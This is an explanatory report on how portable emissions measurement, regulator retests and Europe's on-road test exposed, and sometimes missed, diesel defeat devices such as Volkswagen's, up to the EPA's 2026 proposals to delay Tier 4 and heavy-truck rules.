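A portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) is an instrument carried on a car to measure its exhaust as it drives. Researchers at West Virginia University used one in 2013 to test two Volkswagens and a BMW. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works.

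A probe in an extension of the tailpipe draws off a small sample of exhaust, which travels through a heated line to gas analysers. These measure the concentration of each pollutant in parts per million (ppm). A flow meter in the same extension uses the pressure and temperature of the moving gas to work out how much exhaust is passing. A GPS receiver records speed and position, and a cable to the car's diagnostic port collects engine data such as engine speed, load and exhaust temperature. For each moment of the drive,

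grams per minute = concentration × exhaust flow × density of the pollutant

Adding up the grams over the whole trip and dividing by the distance gives grams per mile.

Suppose a car's exhaust flows at 1.5 cubic metres a minute and contains 200 ppm of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog. Regulators treat all NOx as nitrogen dioxide, which weighs about 1,913 grams per cubic metre, so the car emits 0.0002 × 1.5 × 1,913, or about 0.57 grams a minute. At 60 miles an hour it covers a mile a minute, so it emits about 0.57 grams per mile. That is about eight times the American limit for the three cars, which was 0.07 grams per mile.

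The sample takes time to reach the analysers, so the software shifts the readings back to match each concentration with the right flow. The team fed the analysers gases of known concentration before and after each route and corrected for any drift. The manufacturer's stated error for NOx was up to 2.5 per cent of the full scale, or 40 ppm. In the example, a car at the limit would emit only about 24 ppm, so an error of that size could be larger than the true value for a clean car, but it could not make a clean car appear to emit 15 times the limit.

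### Three diesels in California

The study began because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could achieve low NOx emissions. European researchers had found that diesels emitted, on average, four to seven times the EU's NOx limits on the road. The ICCT decided to test diesels sold in the United States, where limits were tighter. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000.

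The team had planned to work in West Virginia and north Florida but went to southern California to find suitable cars. There it could add tests at the El Monte laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator.

Thompson and colleagues called the cars A, B and C, and the university later identified them in presentations as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta and Passat had the same two-litre engine. The Jetta stored NOx in a trap, which the engine had to clean out regularly by burning a richer fuel mixture. The Passat and the BMW injected urea into the exhaust to turn NOx into harmless gases over a catalyst. The team rented two of the cars and borrowed or bought the third from a private owner. A scan of each car's engine computer found no fault codes.

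The team drove each car on most of five routes: a motorway near Los Angeles, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. They drove most routes at least twice and alternated drivers. They also drove the Passat 3,968 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, but cold and rain stopped the gas analysers for about 40 per cent of the distance.

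The engines were warm at the start of every route, which should have lowered the cars' NOx emissions. A catalyst does little until it heats up. In the laboratory, the Passat's NOx emissions were 92 per cent lower in the second phase of the official test than in the first, which starts with a cold engine.

The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, with multiples of the 0.043 g/km limit in brackets.

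| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Central Los Angeles | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Mountain road | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (9.5) |
| Central San Diego | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | Not tested |
| Central San Francisco | Not tested | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |
| Official cycle at El Monte | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | Not tested |

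Thompson and colleagues reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW was close to the limit on every route except the mountain road. On the Seattle trip the Passat averaged about six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour.

### What the laboratory and the BMW ruled out

A high reading on the road could have several innocent causes, and the laboratory runs addressed some of them. A broken catalyst should have made the Jetta or the Passat fail the official cycle, but both passed easily, using fuel from the same batch as on the road routes. To check whether the portable system (PEMS) was faulty, the team ran it alongside the laboratory's own instruments on the Passat. Over the official cycle the laboratory measured 0.018 grams of NOx per kilometre and the PEMS 0.015,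 so the portable system, if anything, read low.

The El Monte runs also gave some idea of how much hard driving affects emissions. On a more aggressive laboratory cycle with fast acceleration, the Jetta emitted about 58 per cent more NOx than the limit for the official cycle, a much smaller excess than on the road.

The BMW's results also showed that a diesel could stay near the American limit in real traffic. The car drove the same motorway and city streets as the Volkswagens and used the same type of urea system as the Passat. With its added equipment, it weighed about 16 per cent more than in its official test, compared with about 10 per cent for the Volkswagens, so the extra weight cannot explain why the Volkswagens did so much worse.

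The comparison was limited because the BMW was heavier, had a larger engine and came from another maker, and because only one car of each model was tested. The BMW also emitted nearly ten times the limit on the mountain road, which is a reason not to treat a high reading as proof of cheating.

Thompson and colleagues offered four possible reasons for the gap between the Passat and the BMW: a different control strategy, a different type of catalyst, a catalyst that was too small, or a decision to inject less urea so that owners would refill the tank less often. They found that the Jetta's NOx emissions rose by 19 to 97 per cent on runs when it was burning soot out of its particulate filter. But the car still emitted 0.41 to 1.38 grams of NOx per kilometre on runs without this cleaning. They gave only engineering explanations and did not accuse Volkswagen of anything.

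They also had a legal reason for caution. Cars had to meet the limit on the laboratory cycle, and the United States did not require road tests of passenger cars. So emitting 35 times the limit on a mountain road was not in itself an offence. Defeat devices were illegal, but the definition allows emission controls to weaken in some circumstances, for example to protect the engine from damage, so a regulator had to know why emissions rose to show a violation.

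### Sixteen months to an admission

The team presented its data at a conference in March 2014 and submitted the final report on 15 May. Oliver Schmidt, Volkswagen's head of environmental compliance in the United States, saw the problem at once. "It should first be decided whether we are honest," he wrote to a colleague. *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, by Thiruvengadam, who carried out the road tests, quotes the email.

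For the next year, according to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen told the EPA and CARB that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions had caused the high readings. In December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall to fix the problem. CARB then tested the repair in the laboratory and on the road with a PEMS, and found that emissions had fallen somewhat but were still far too high.

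According to CARB's letter to Volkswagen, its staff narrowed down the cause by writing a special laboratory cycle that repeated the middle phase of the official test many times. The new cycle revealed the problem on rollers, where weather and traffic played no part. The car's NOx emissions rose as the cycle went on, although the catalyst was hot enough to work. None of the technical faults that Volkswagen suggested could explain these results.

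Volkswagen needed new annual certificates to sell its 2016 diesels, and the EPA and CARB told the company they would not approve them until it explained the emissions and showed that the new cars did not have the same problem. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars contained a defeat device. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university and the ICCT with raising the questions that started the investigation.

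The threat to withhold certification worked because it shifted the burden of proof to Volkswagen. The EPA would have had to show that the company had broken the law to fine it, but could withhold a certificate just by finding its explanation inadequate. Each month without an adequate explanation could then cost Volkswagen sales, however likely investigators were to find the software themselves. The university could publish its measurements but couldn't make Volkswagen respond to them.

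### What the software did

The engine control unit is a computer that decides how much fuel to inject and how hard to run the emission controls. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, examined the program stored in it (its firmware) and technical documents that car tuning enthusiasts trade online. They could not be sure that every document was authentic, but they checked the key parts against the program code.

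They found a function that Bosch, which built the control unit and its software, called the "customer-specific acoustic condition". Its result is a single variable, which is 1 when the car might be in a test and 0 when it is not. One version worked like this:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. The permitted ranges are so wide that almost any start below about 2,000 metres passes, and the variable becomes 1.
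2. The software then measures how far the car has gone and how much time has passed since it first exceeded a set speed.
3. It compares the distance with seven pairs of curves. Each pair gives the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that time if it were following a particular test.
4. If the car strays outside a pair of curves, the software rules out that test until the engine next starts. Once it has ruled out all seven, the variable becomes 0 and the car switches to its road settings.

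Two other conditions could end test mode, one based on the time since the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough and one on the number of engine revolutions.

The American city test covers 17.8 kilometres in about 31 minutes. A driver who holds 100 kilometres an hour for ten minutes covers nearly the same distance in a third of the time, so the software can rule out that test. CARB's special cycle would similarly have let the software rule out the test, because a car that keeps repeating one phase eventually covers a different distance from the one expected in the full test.

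The software stayed in test mode until it had evidence that the car was not being tested, so that it would err only by treating a road trip as a test. That error made the car run cleaner than it needed to for a while, at little loss to the maker, whereas the opposite error could expose the cheat.

Later versions had ten profiles, and three of them also used the steering wheel. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from the centre for over a second, the software ruled out those three, because a car on test rollers doesn't need steering. Contag and colleagues found this check in Passat firmware dated December 2014, the month of the recall. The date alone doesn't show that Volkswagen installed the check through the recall, and the researchers trace the change to ten profiles to 2009.

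Other parts of the engine software read the variable and chose between two sets of parameters. One of the affected systems sends some exhaust back into the engine, which reduces NOx but produces more soot. jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017), a blog post that quotes the findings, reports that test detection changed this system in at least 268 firmware versions. More soot wears out the particulate filter sooner. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that in normal use the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, not the required 120,000. Several Volkswagen models reportedly also limited urea injection outside the test, so one of the university's four guesses about the Passat was nearly right.

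The researchers analysed 926 firmware versions and found a potential defeat device in 406. This 44 per cent is not an estimate of the share of all diesels that had one, because most of the versions came from Volkswagen's own repair portal or from tuning enthusiasts, and the search tool looked for a device the researchers already understood. They also identified a simpler, timer-based device in a Fiat. Their evidence suggests Bosch wrote the code for both companies, which then switched it on by entering their own parameters.

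One of the paper's co-authors, Felix Domke, had already studied the function in a Volkswagen Sharan. In a talk transcribed on Amara, the speaker describes confirming the test detection on his own Sharan by driving the test cycle and recording the engine's data. The drive showed that the software actually did what its code made possible.

### How much one case can prove

Thiruvengadam wrote that his university team "did not find any defeat devices", and testing three cars could not have identified one. The road tests showed a large gap between two cars' emissions on the road and in the laboratory. CARB's follow-up tests showed that the gap remained after a repair and was not caused by the weather, the traffic or a cold catalyst. At the time, only Volkswagen's admission established that the gap was deliberate. Researchers published their analysis of the code later, when they knew roughly what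 to look for.

Laboratory checks clearly failed in this case. The device operated for at least six years, and in that time neither Volkswagen's own tests of customers' cars nor the EPA's laboratory tests of a few dozen vehicles a year revealed a problem.

Nobody knows how often road testing catches cheats in general, because an undetected defeat device leaves no record. If two devices were on sale in 2013, road testing exposed half of them. If there were 20, it exposed 5 per cent. Domke and Burger report in *10 years of Dieselgate* that Domke examined dozens of engine control programs after 2015, and that the suspicious logic he found "more often than not" turned out to be what a court accepted as a defeat device. He chose which programs to study, so this is not an estimate for the whole industry, but it suggests that Volkswagen was far from alone.

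Researchers in Europe had measured high NOx emissions on the road before the American study began, but their measurements had not led any carmaker to admit cheating. The difference may lie in what happened afterwards. A road test exposes a cheat only if someone runs it, it reveals a gap that ordinary engineering cannot easily explain, and an authority insists on an answer. If each of these independently has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all three is about 12 per cent, even if the instruments work perfectly.

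In Volkswagen's case, several of these steps depended on luck. The ICCT expected clean cars, the search for vehicles happened to take the team to California, and the comparison car happened to perform well on most routes. Thiruvengadam wrote that "serendipity played a major role". A regulator can't plan on luck, but it can commission road tests regularly, include several makers, and keep the power to refuse the next certificate.

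Surprise probably helped too, because in 2013 Volkswagen had little reason to design its software for a road test that no American rule required. Once carmakers know that regulators will measure cars on the road, they have a reason to study those tests as closely as the laboratory cycle.

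## Retests by the EPA and the California Air Resources Board

Volkswagen sold its diesels in the United States for years while the EPA had several ways to retest them. The agency could repeat a maker's tests before approving a model, require the maker to test customers' cars, and test customers' cars itself. California ran its own checks. These checks can catch an ordinary misstatement, but until 2015 nearly all of them used the same few driving patterns.

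### From the prototype to the customer's car

The EPA certifies cars by test group, a set of models that share an engine design and emission controls. Blubaugh (2021), in *EPA vehicle and engine compliance*, counted about 600 certificates for 36 makers of cars and light trucks, or roughly 17 each.

The maker must show that each group meets the limits on five standard cycles. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, lists them: city driving, highway driving, aggressive driving, city driving at 20 degrees Fahrenheit, and driving at 95 degrees with the air conditioning on.

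The application must also disclose every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or gear and changes the emission controls in response. Nearly every modern engine has some. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving is an illegal defeat device unless the standard test cycles largely cover the conditions in which it operates, it protects the car from damage or accident, it works only while the engine starts, or it serves an emergency vehicle.

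The EPA runs its confirmatory tests, some random and some targeted, at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They amount to 10 to 15 per cent of the tests that makers perform, according to the EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*. The EPA's compliance report for 2008 lists vehicles that failed these tests and needed a change of calibration (the settings of the engine's controls).

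If a maker has 17 test groups and each has a one-in-eight chance of a retest, the chance that the EPA retests at least one is about 90 per cent. A maker that inflates the figures for its whole range will therefore probably face a retest within a year, but if it falsifies the figures for only one group, that group will probably not be retested.

Since 2004, carmakers have had to find privately owned cars and test them at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles. The EPA posts the results as *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data*. This is still self-certification because the maker runs the tests, but the cars are ones that ordinary drivers have used and perhaps neglected.

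eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, the online text of the federal regulations, requires the maker to test more cars when at least half the cars tested exceed a limit and the average for all the cars tested is at least 1.3 times that limit. Four cars that emit 0.06, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.15 grams of NOx per mile against a limit of 0.07 would not trigger more tests, because half exceed the limit but the average is only 1.25 times the limit. If the extra tests reveal a widespread failure, the maker may have to recall the cars.

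The EPA also tests customers' cars itself, typically on the standard cycles at Ann Arbor. It has described the main purpose of this surveillance as informing both the agency and the makers about how cars perform in use. The agency tells makers which tests it will run, lets them attend the vehicle preparation and testing, and gives them the results. This openness makes sense for finding defects, such as a catalyst that wears out too soon, but it is a poor way to catch a company that already knows why its cars pollute too much. The EPA can also run special investigations outside this routine, and the number of these varies.

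Inspections can reveal faults that a retest alone would not explain. Blubaugh reports that the EPA made 91 field inspections between 2014 and 2017, across all the vehicle and engine industries it regulates. Sixteen were formal audits in which the agency passes or fails the products. Inspectors found faulty measurement software, improper calibration, missing records and test fuel that did not meet the specification.

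### An ordinary retest catches Hyundai and Kia

In 2012 the EPA tested a Hyundai Elantra as part of its regular audit of fuel economy figures. Drivers had complained about Hyundai's ratings, and the agency's results did not match the company's. The EPA then extended its testing to other models from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia. That November, the companies agreed to lower the ratings on about 900,000 cars from model years 2011 to 2013.

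Much of the error came from the coast-down test, in which a driver takes the car up to speed on a track, shifts into neutral and lets it slow down. The rate of slowing is used to calculate the air and rolling resistance that the laboratory rollers must imitate. If the maker reports too little resistance, the engine does less work on the rollers and the car appears to use less fuel. Hyundai and Kia blamed procedural errors in their Korean tests. The government later alleged that they had used favourable results rather than the average of many tests.

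The Elantra had no software that behaved differently at Ann Arbor, so an independent measurement could expose the wrong figure. But a laboratory that set its rollers with the maker's own resistance figure would have repeated the mistake, because a retest can only find errors in the steps it redoes.

### California's parallel checks

Federal law stops most states from setting their own emission limits for new cars. California can do so if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may then adopt California's limits. A maker that wants to sell a model in California therefore needs CARB's certification as well as the EPA's. CARB tested cars at El Monte until it opened a larger laboratory in Riverside in 2021. It also receives makers' reports of warranty claims on emission parts, which can point to a failing component before testing finds it.

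A second agency adds most when it runs tests the first does not. If CARB had only repeated the federal cycles, Volkswagen's diesels would have passed in California too. CARB's staff found the problem by using a test cycle they wrote themselves, during the investigation that followed the university's road tests. The Inspector General's auditors later urged the EPA to develop protocols for sharing information with CARB, and the EPA agreed.

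### Why every layer missed Volkswagen

The checks varied the car, its age and the tester. Before 2015, they hardly varied the driving.

| Check | Who runs it | Which car | Driving pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification test | Maker | Prototype | Standard cycles |
| Confirmatory test | EPA | Usually a prototype | Standard cycles |
| In-use verification | Maker | Customers' cars | Standard cycles |
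| In-use surveillance | EPA | Customers' cars | Typically standard cycles |
| Special testing, since 2015 | EPA | Selected models | Altered cycles, new cycles and road driving |

Volkswagen's software recognised the standard cycles, so in the first four rows the cars ran with their emission controls fully on.

The EPA gave the Inspector General's auditors three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels made up a very small share of American cars and did not seem to merit extraordinary oversight. Volkswagen had not disclosed its software. The agency relied on standard test cycles and had no means of detecting such a sophisticated device.

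The first reason is a reasonable basis for rationing tests if the concern is total pollution. But if the EPA neglects a category because it is small, a maker can work out that cheating there is safer. The second reason explains little, since a company that installs a defeat device is unlikely to list it on a form. The third is the real explanation, although the agency had plenty of warning that such devices existed.

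Volkswagen had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars of model year 1973. In 1995 the EPA brought a case against General Motors over undisclosed fuelling strategies that weakened emission controls on 470,000 Cadillacs. In 1998 it brought one against Ford over 60,000 vans. It also discovered in the 1990s that several makers of heavy truck engines were using electronic controls that saved fuel but increased pollution (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2019). In response, the EPA made major changes to its truck programme, and heavy-duty engines now undergo on-road tests with portable instruments, but it did not impose an equivalent requirement on cars.

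TransportPolicy's page *US* says the early testing programmes deterred manufacturers from reporting fraudulent results. That may well be true of invented numbers, which a retest can contradict. But Volkswagen's reported numbers were genuine measurements of cars in test mode, so a retest that also triggered test mode would not contradict them.

### Driving patterns the maker does not know

On 25 September 2015, a week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told car makers in a letter that it might test any vehicle using driving cycles and conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet in normal use. It did not publish these cycles and conditions in advance, so makers could no longer be sure that a car's software would recognise every test.

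The EPA calls the new work "special testing". Its staff run variations of the standard cycles, write new cycles, and drive cars on the road with portable emissions measurement systems (PEMS). A variation can be as small as changing the order of a cycle's phases. If a car's NOx jumps after only that change, engineering limits are unlikely to be the cause, because the catalyst and the load are much the same.

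The first result came within weeks, on 2 November 2015, when the EPA alleged that Volkswagen's larger three-litre diesels also carried a defeat device and emitted up to nine times the limit in normal driving. The agency said its new tests had led directly to that finding.

The Inspector General's auditors concluded in 2018 that the new controls gave reasonable, though not absolute, assurance against fraud. They noted that special testing had already caught other manufacturers, which shows that the tests can work but not what share of cheats they catch. The auditors also asked the EPA for a formal risk assessment, performance measures and a defined role for special testing, which suggests that the programme still depended a good deal on its staff's judgement. By 2021 the Ann Arbor laboratory offered testing by "standard and nonstandard" methods (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2021).

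Outsiders can say little about how often the EPA has used these methods since. As of March 2025, the latest progress report listed in the EPA's *Compliance Activity Reports for Vehicles and Engines* was from April 2019 and covered model years 2014 to 2017.

### Fiat Chrysler's diesels

In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight auxiliary emission control devices in about 104,000 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups. The agency said it found the devices through the expanded tests it had begun in September 2015. At first it alleged only that the company had not disclosed them, and it continued investigating whether they were defeat devices. The disclosure rule let the EPA bring a case before it had worked out what each device was for.

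West Virginia University had tested five of these vehicles in 2016. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* describes how Besch, Chalagalla and Carder compared emissions on the road and in the laboratory. They drove a mixed route around Morgantown, West Virginia, and built a laboratory cycle from the speeds of such a drive. In both places they used fuel from the same filling station and measured the exhaust with the same type of portable system.

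The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre. The limit was 0.043. The ranges cover cold, warm and hot starts, and the numbers in brackets are multiples of the limit.

| Vehicle | Official city cycle, cold start, on rollers | Morgantown driving, on rollers | Morgantown route, on the road | Hilly motorway route, on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ram 2014, before recall | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.82 (19) |
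| Ram 2014, second vehicle | 0.057 | 0.018 | 0.16–0.28 | 0.49 (11) |
| Ram 2015 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.30–0.50 | 0.79 (18) |
| Jeep 2014, after recall | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.51 (12) |
| Jeep 2015 | 0.076 | 0.006 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.52 (12) |

The 2015 Jeep emitted 17 to 27 times as much NOx on the Morgantown route as on laboratory rollers at similar speeds. The other four vehicles emitted about 6 to 15 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

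The rollers did not reproduce the road's hills, and on the road the vehicles carried instruments and people that brought them to 10 to 13 per cent above their official test weight. Engine loads for the 2014 Jeep were still similar on the rollers and on the road, except for the highest loads. Besch and colleagues noted that the higher loads on the road should have created better conditions for the catalyst, which works better when hot.

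The contrast between laboratory and road results is less clear for these cars than for Volkswagen's. All five exceeded the limit by 30 to 100 per cent on the cold-start official cycle in the university's laboratory, although Besch and colleagues thought the laboratory results as a whole suggested that the vehicles complied. The case for suspicion therefore rests mainly on the difference between the road and laboratory results in the Morgantown tests.

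Carder told WVUToday, the university's news service, that he would not be surprised by trip averages three or four times higher on the road than in the laboratory. He said a factor of 20 pointed to different emission control strategies, but his team had not examined whether regulators had agreed to them. Only the EPA and CARB, which hold the makers' disclosures, could check that.

The study also tested a recall that Fiat Chrysler issued in April 2016, which replaced the catalyst and the part that injects urea, and reprogrammed the engine computer. The 2014 Jeep's road emissions fell by about 80 to 90 per cent on the Morgantown route, but by only about a third on the motorway route, where they stayed at nearly 12 times the limit. The 2014 Ram's emissions showed no statistically significant change on any route. The team then swapped old and new parts and software to find out which mattered,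 but the results were inconclusive, partly because the replacement computers may not have held the exact settings of the originals. If a maker had to prove a recall repair only on the official cycle, an ineffective repair could produce much the same results as an effective one.

### What the EPA proposed to change in 2026

The EPA adopted its Tier 4 standards for cars in April 2024. They lower the fleet average for NOx and organic gases from 30 milligrams per mile to 15 by model year 2032, cut the limit on soot particles from 3 milligrams per mile to 0.5, and add tests. In May 2026 the agency proposed postponing all of this from model year 2027 to 2029 (EPA, *Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1*, 2026).

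Tier 4 would require cars to meet a soot limit at −7°C. The present rules, Tier 3, set no soot limit in the cold. Tier 4 also adds tests in which the driver sets off soon after starting the engine, or starts it when it is neither cold nor fully warm. Cars would have to meet the same limit at high altitude as at low altitude.

Tier 4 would also measure aggressive driving separately, whereas Tier 3 averages it with other driving. Under the earlier Tier 2 rules, according to Besch and colleagues, the weights were 35 per cent for the city cycle, 28 per cent for aggressive driving and 37 per cent for driving with the air conditioning on. With those weights, a car that emits 0.02 grams per mile on the two gentler cycles and 0.10 on the aggressive one averages 0.042, which hides most of the excess without the maker breaking any rule.

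The EPA's main reason for the delay is that makers need more time. When it wrote the standards, it expected makers to sell many electric cars, which count as zero in the fleet average. Since then Congress has ended buyers' tax credits early and voided a waiver for California's rules, and the EPA now expects much lower electric sales in 2027 and 2028. Without the delay, makers would have to clean up petrol cars they had not planned to change, and the agency says adjusting production plans takes a year to 18 months.

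The argument for delay is stronger for the limits than for the tests. The EPA could ask makers to run the new tests and report the results without enforcing the new limits yet, though this would take up laboratory time. The agency responds that waiting lets makers keep using familiar procedures while they develop cleaner petrol cars. It also plans a second rule that may change the Tier 4 tests, so they may never take effect in their current form. Because Tier 4's test cycles are public, a maker could program a car to recognise them. The new tests would therefore do more to limit legal tuning to the test than to catch defeat devices, which special testing is meant to catch.

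For heavy trucks, the July 2026 proposal would keep the present warranty periods for emission parts, which a 2023 rule was due to lengthen from model year 2027, and delay longer useful-life periods until 2030. Useful life is the mileage or number of years over which an engine must meet its limits, so a shorter useful life means fewer old trucks can fail an in-use test. EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026) also proposes to let makers pay penalties instead of meeting the 2027 limits, and to use warning lights and sounds instead of forcing trucks with faulty urea systems to slow down.

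The EPA wants to make new trucks cheaper and give makers time to prove that their technology lasts. Longer warranties were the largest part of the cost increase it had projected for the 2023 rule. According to *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the EPA concedes that higher operating costs would offset much of the saving. The firm sees the proposal as part of a pattern of playing down in-use compliance. It expects significantly fewer trucks to have properly working emission controls, because owners will have less reason to repair them. That is a prediction, but the incentive is clear, because a repair under warranty costs the owner nothing and a truck that slows down is hard to ignore.

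Both measures were still proposals when the EPA last updated its web pages on them, on 22 May 2026 for Tier 4 and 22 July for trucks. Comments on the Tier 4 delay closed on 6 July. Van Ness Feldman expected a final truck rule some time after comments closed on 29 August, and some makers would probably already hold their 2027 certificates by then.

The dispute over California concerns who may set limits and withhold approval. A congressional resolution that became law in June 2025 voided the EPA's waiver for the state's Advanced Clean Cars II standards. Supporters of the resolution said the standards amounted to a national mandate for electric cars. California and other states sued, arguing that a waiver is not the kind of rule Congress can cancel by such a resolution. In July 2026, the law firm Van Ness Feldman described the wider fight over the state's new-vehicle standards as still in the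 courts.

CARB can still run its laboratory and measure exhaust under the resolution. But Volkswagen confessed when both agencies withheld approval of its next models, and CARB would have less to withhold if it lost the power to set its own standards. States keep authority over vehicles already in use. Van Ness Feldman suggests that California and other states may use that authority for stricter periodic inspections and more roadside monitoring, which would measure cars and trucks as people drive them.

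## Europe's on-road test before and after 2017

Unlike the United States, the European Union adopted a limit on the on-road emissions of passenger cars. Since September 2017, a new car model has had to pass the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test before a national authority can approve it. A driver takes the car through ordinary traffic with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) on board. Researchers had been measuring European diesels on the road for years before the rule, so their results can be compared with later ones.

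### Diesels on the road before 2017

Under the Euro 5 standard, a diesel car could emit up to 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory. Euro 6 cut the limit to 80. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, fitted PEMS to 12 petrol and diesel vehicles and reported in 2011 that the diesels averaged about 930 mg/km on the road. The Euro 5 diesels among them averaged about 620, more than three times their limit.

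*Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) pooled road data from 97 trips, totalling more than 6,400 kilometres, in 15 diesels from six makers. Three of the cars were those West Virginia University had tested. On average, the cars emitted about 570 mg/km of nitrogen oxides, 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit. The cleanest car just met the limit, and the dirtiest emitted 25.4 times the limit.

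Both the cleanest and the dirtiest car injected urea into the exhaust, so the type of equipment does not explain the difference between them. How the maker sized and adjusted it probably matters more. Much of the NOx came in bursts of a few seconds, when a car climbed a hill or pulled away from a standstill. The data on these 15 cars came from organisations willing to share it, so the sample was not random and 7.1 may not be the average for all diesels on sale.

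The British government tested more cars after Volkswagen's admission. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016) took diesels from hire fleets so that makers could not prepare them, and reported road results for 19 Euro 5 and 19 Euro 6 cars. To look for software like Volkswagen's, engineers ran the laboratory cycle with a warm engine, then twice in succession, then with the fast section first. They also drove the cycle on a test track, once at speeds 10 per cent higher than normal. A Skoda known to contain Volkswagen's software emitted far more NOx when the fast section came first. No other maker's car showed signs of detecting the test.

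| NOx | Euro 5 diesels | Euro 6 diesels |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 180 mg/km | 80 mg/km |
| Official laboratory test, cold engine | All within the limit, with a 5% tolerance | 41 mg/km on average |
| Same cycle in the laboratory, warm engine | 21% above the limit on average | 78 mg/km on average |
| Same cycle on a test track, warm engine | Over 5 times the warm laboratory figure | About 4.5 times the warm laboratory figure |
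| Public roads, average | 1,135 mg/km | 500 mg/km |
| Public roads, range | About 3 to 10 times the limit | Under 2 to over 12 times the limit |

The Euro 6 cars emitted 56 per cent less NOx on the road than the Euro 5 cars, and the limit had also fallen by 56 per cent. The tighter standard therefore seems to have reduced real emissions, but on the road both generations emitted a little over six times their laboratory limits. The instruments and a passenger added about 220 kilograms, which the engineers estimated could raise NOx by at most 10 per cent.

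### How the RDE test works

The maker chooses a car to represent a family of similar models and has to show the approval authority that the choice is fair. The test then has five steps.

1. **Route.** The authority proposes a trip with urban, rural and motorway driving, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017). It lasts 90 to 120 minutes, with about a third of the distance in each category and at least 16 kilometres in each. Speed decides the category: up to 60 km/h is urban, 60 to 90 is rural and anything faster is motorway. A traffic jam on a motorway therefore counts as urban driving.
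2. **Weather and altitude.** Normal conditions are 0 to 30°C and up to 700 metres above sea level. The test also allows "extended" conditions, from −7 to 35°C and up to 1,300 metres, but the tester divides emissions measured in them by 1.6. In the first years the lower temperature bounds were milder, at 3°C and −2°C.
3. **Driving style.** After the trip, the tester calculates from the speed record whether the driver accelerated too harshly or too gently. Either makes the trip invalid. So does a route that climbs 1,200 metres or more per 100 kilometres.
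4. **Normalisation.** The tester adjusts the result if the trip was unusually demanding.
5. **Comparison.** The result must stay under the road limit for the whole trip and, separately, for the urban part.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) kept two methods of normalising emissions. One compared the carbon dioxide (CO2) from overlapping stretches of the trip with the car's laboratory CO2, and gave unusual stretches less weight. The other sorted the driving by power at the wheels and reweighted it to match a standard pattern. The Commission later replaced both with a simpler rule. The measured NOx counts in full unless the car emitted much more CO2 than in the laboratory, a sign of a hard trip. If the car emitted 1.6 times its laboratory CO2 and 150 mg/km of NOx, the tester divides 150 by 1.6 and records 94 mg/km.

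The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor:

road limit = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

The 2016 formula also contains a term that could vary the limit with the difficulty of the trip, but the Commission set it to 1.

| Stage | Conformity factor for NOx | Road limit for a diesel car | New models from | All new cars from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2.1 | 168 mg/km | September 2017 | September 2019 |
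| Euro 6d | 1.43 | 114 mg/km | January 2020 | January 2021 |
| Euro 6e | 1.10 | 88 mg/km | September 2023 | September 2024 |

The adjustments add to these allowances. At a factor of 1.43, a diesel that emits 180 mg/km throughout a trip at −5°C passes, because dividing 180 by 1.6 gives 112.5, which is below the 114.4 mg/km allowed. The 180 mg/km it emits is more than twice the laboratory limit but far below the averages that the British engineers measured in 2016.

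### How governments and courts dealt with the factors

The Commission set up a working group on road testing in January 2011 that included carmakers. The JRC published feasibility studies in 2011 and 2013, according to European Commission records. The group agreed on a trial period in which carmakers would only report their road results. In October 2015, a month after the Volkswagen scandal broke, national governments voted for looser binding factors than the Commission had proposed. A motion in the European Parliament to veto them failed in February 2016 by 323 votes to 317.

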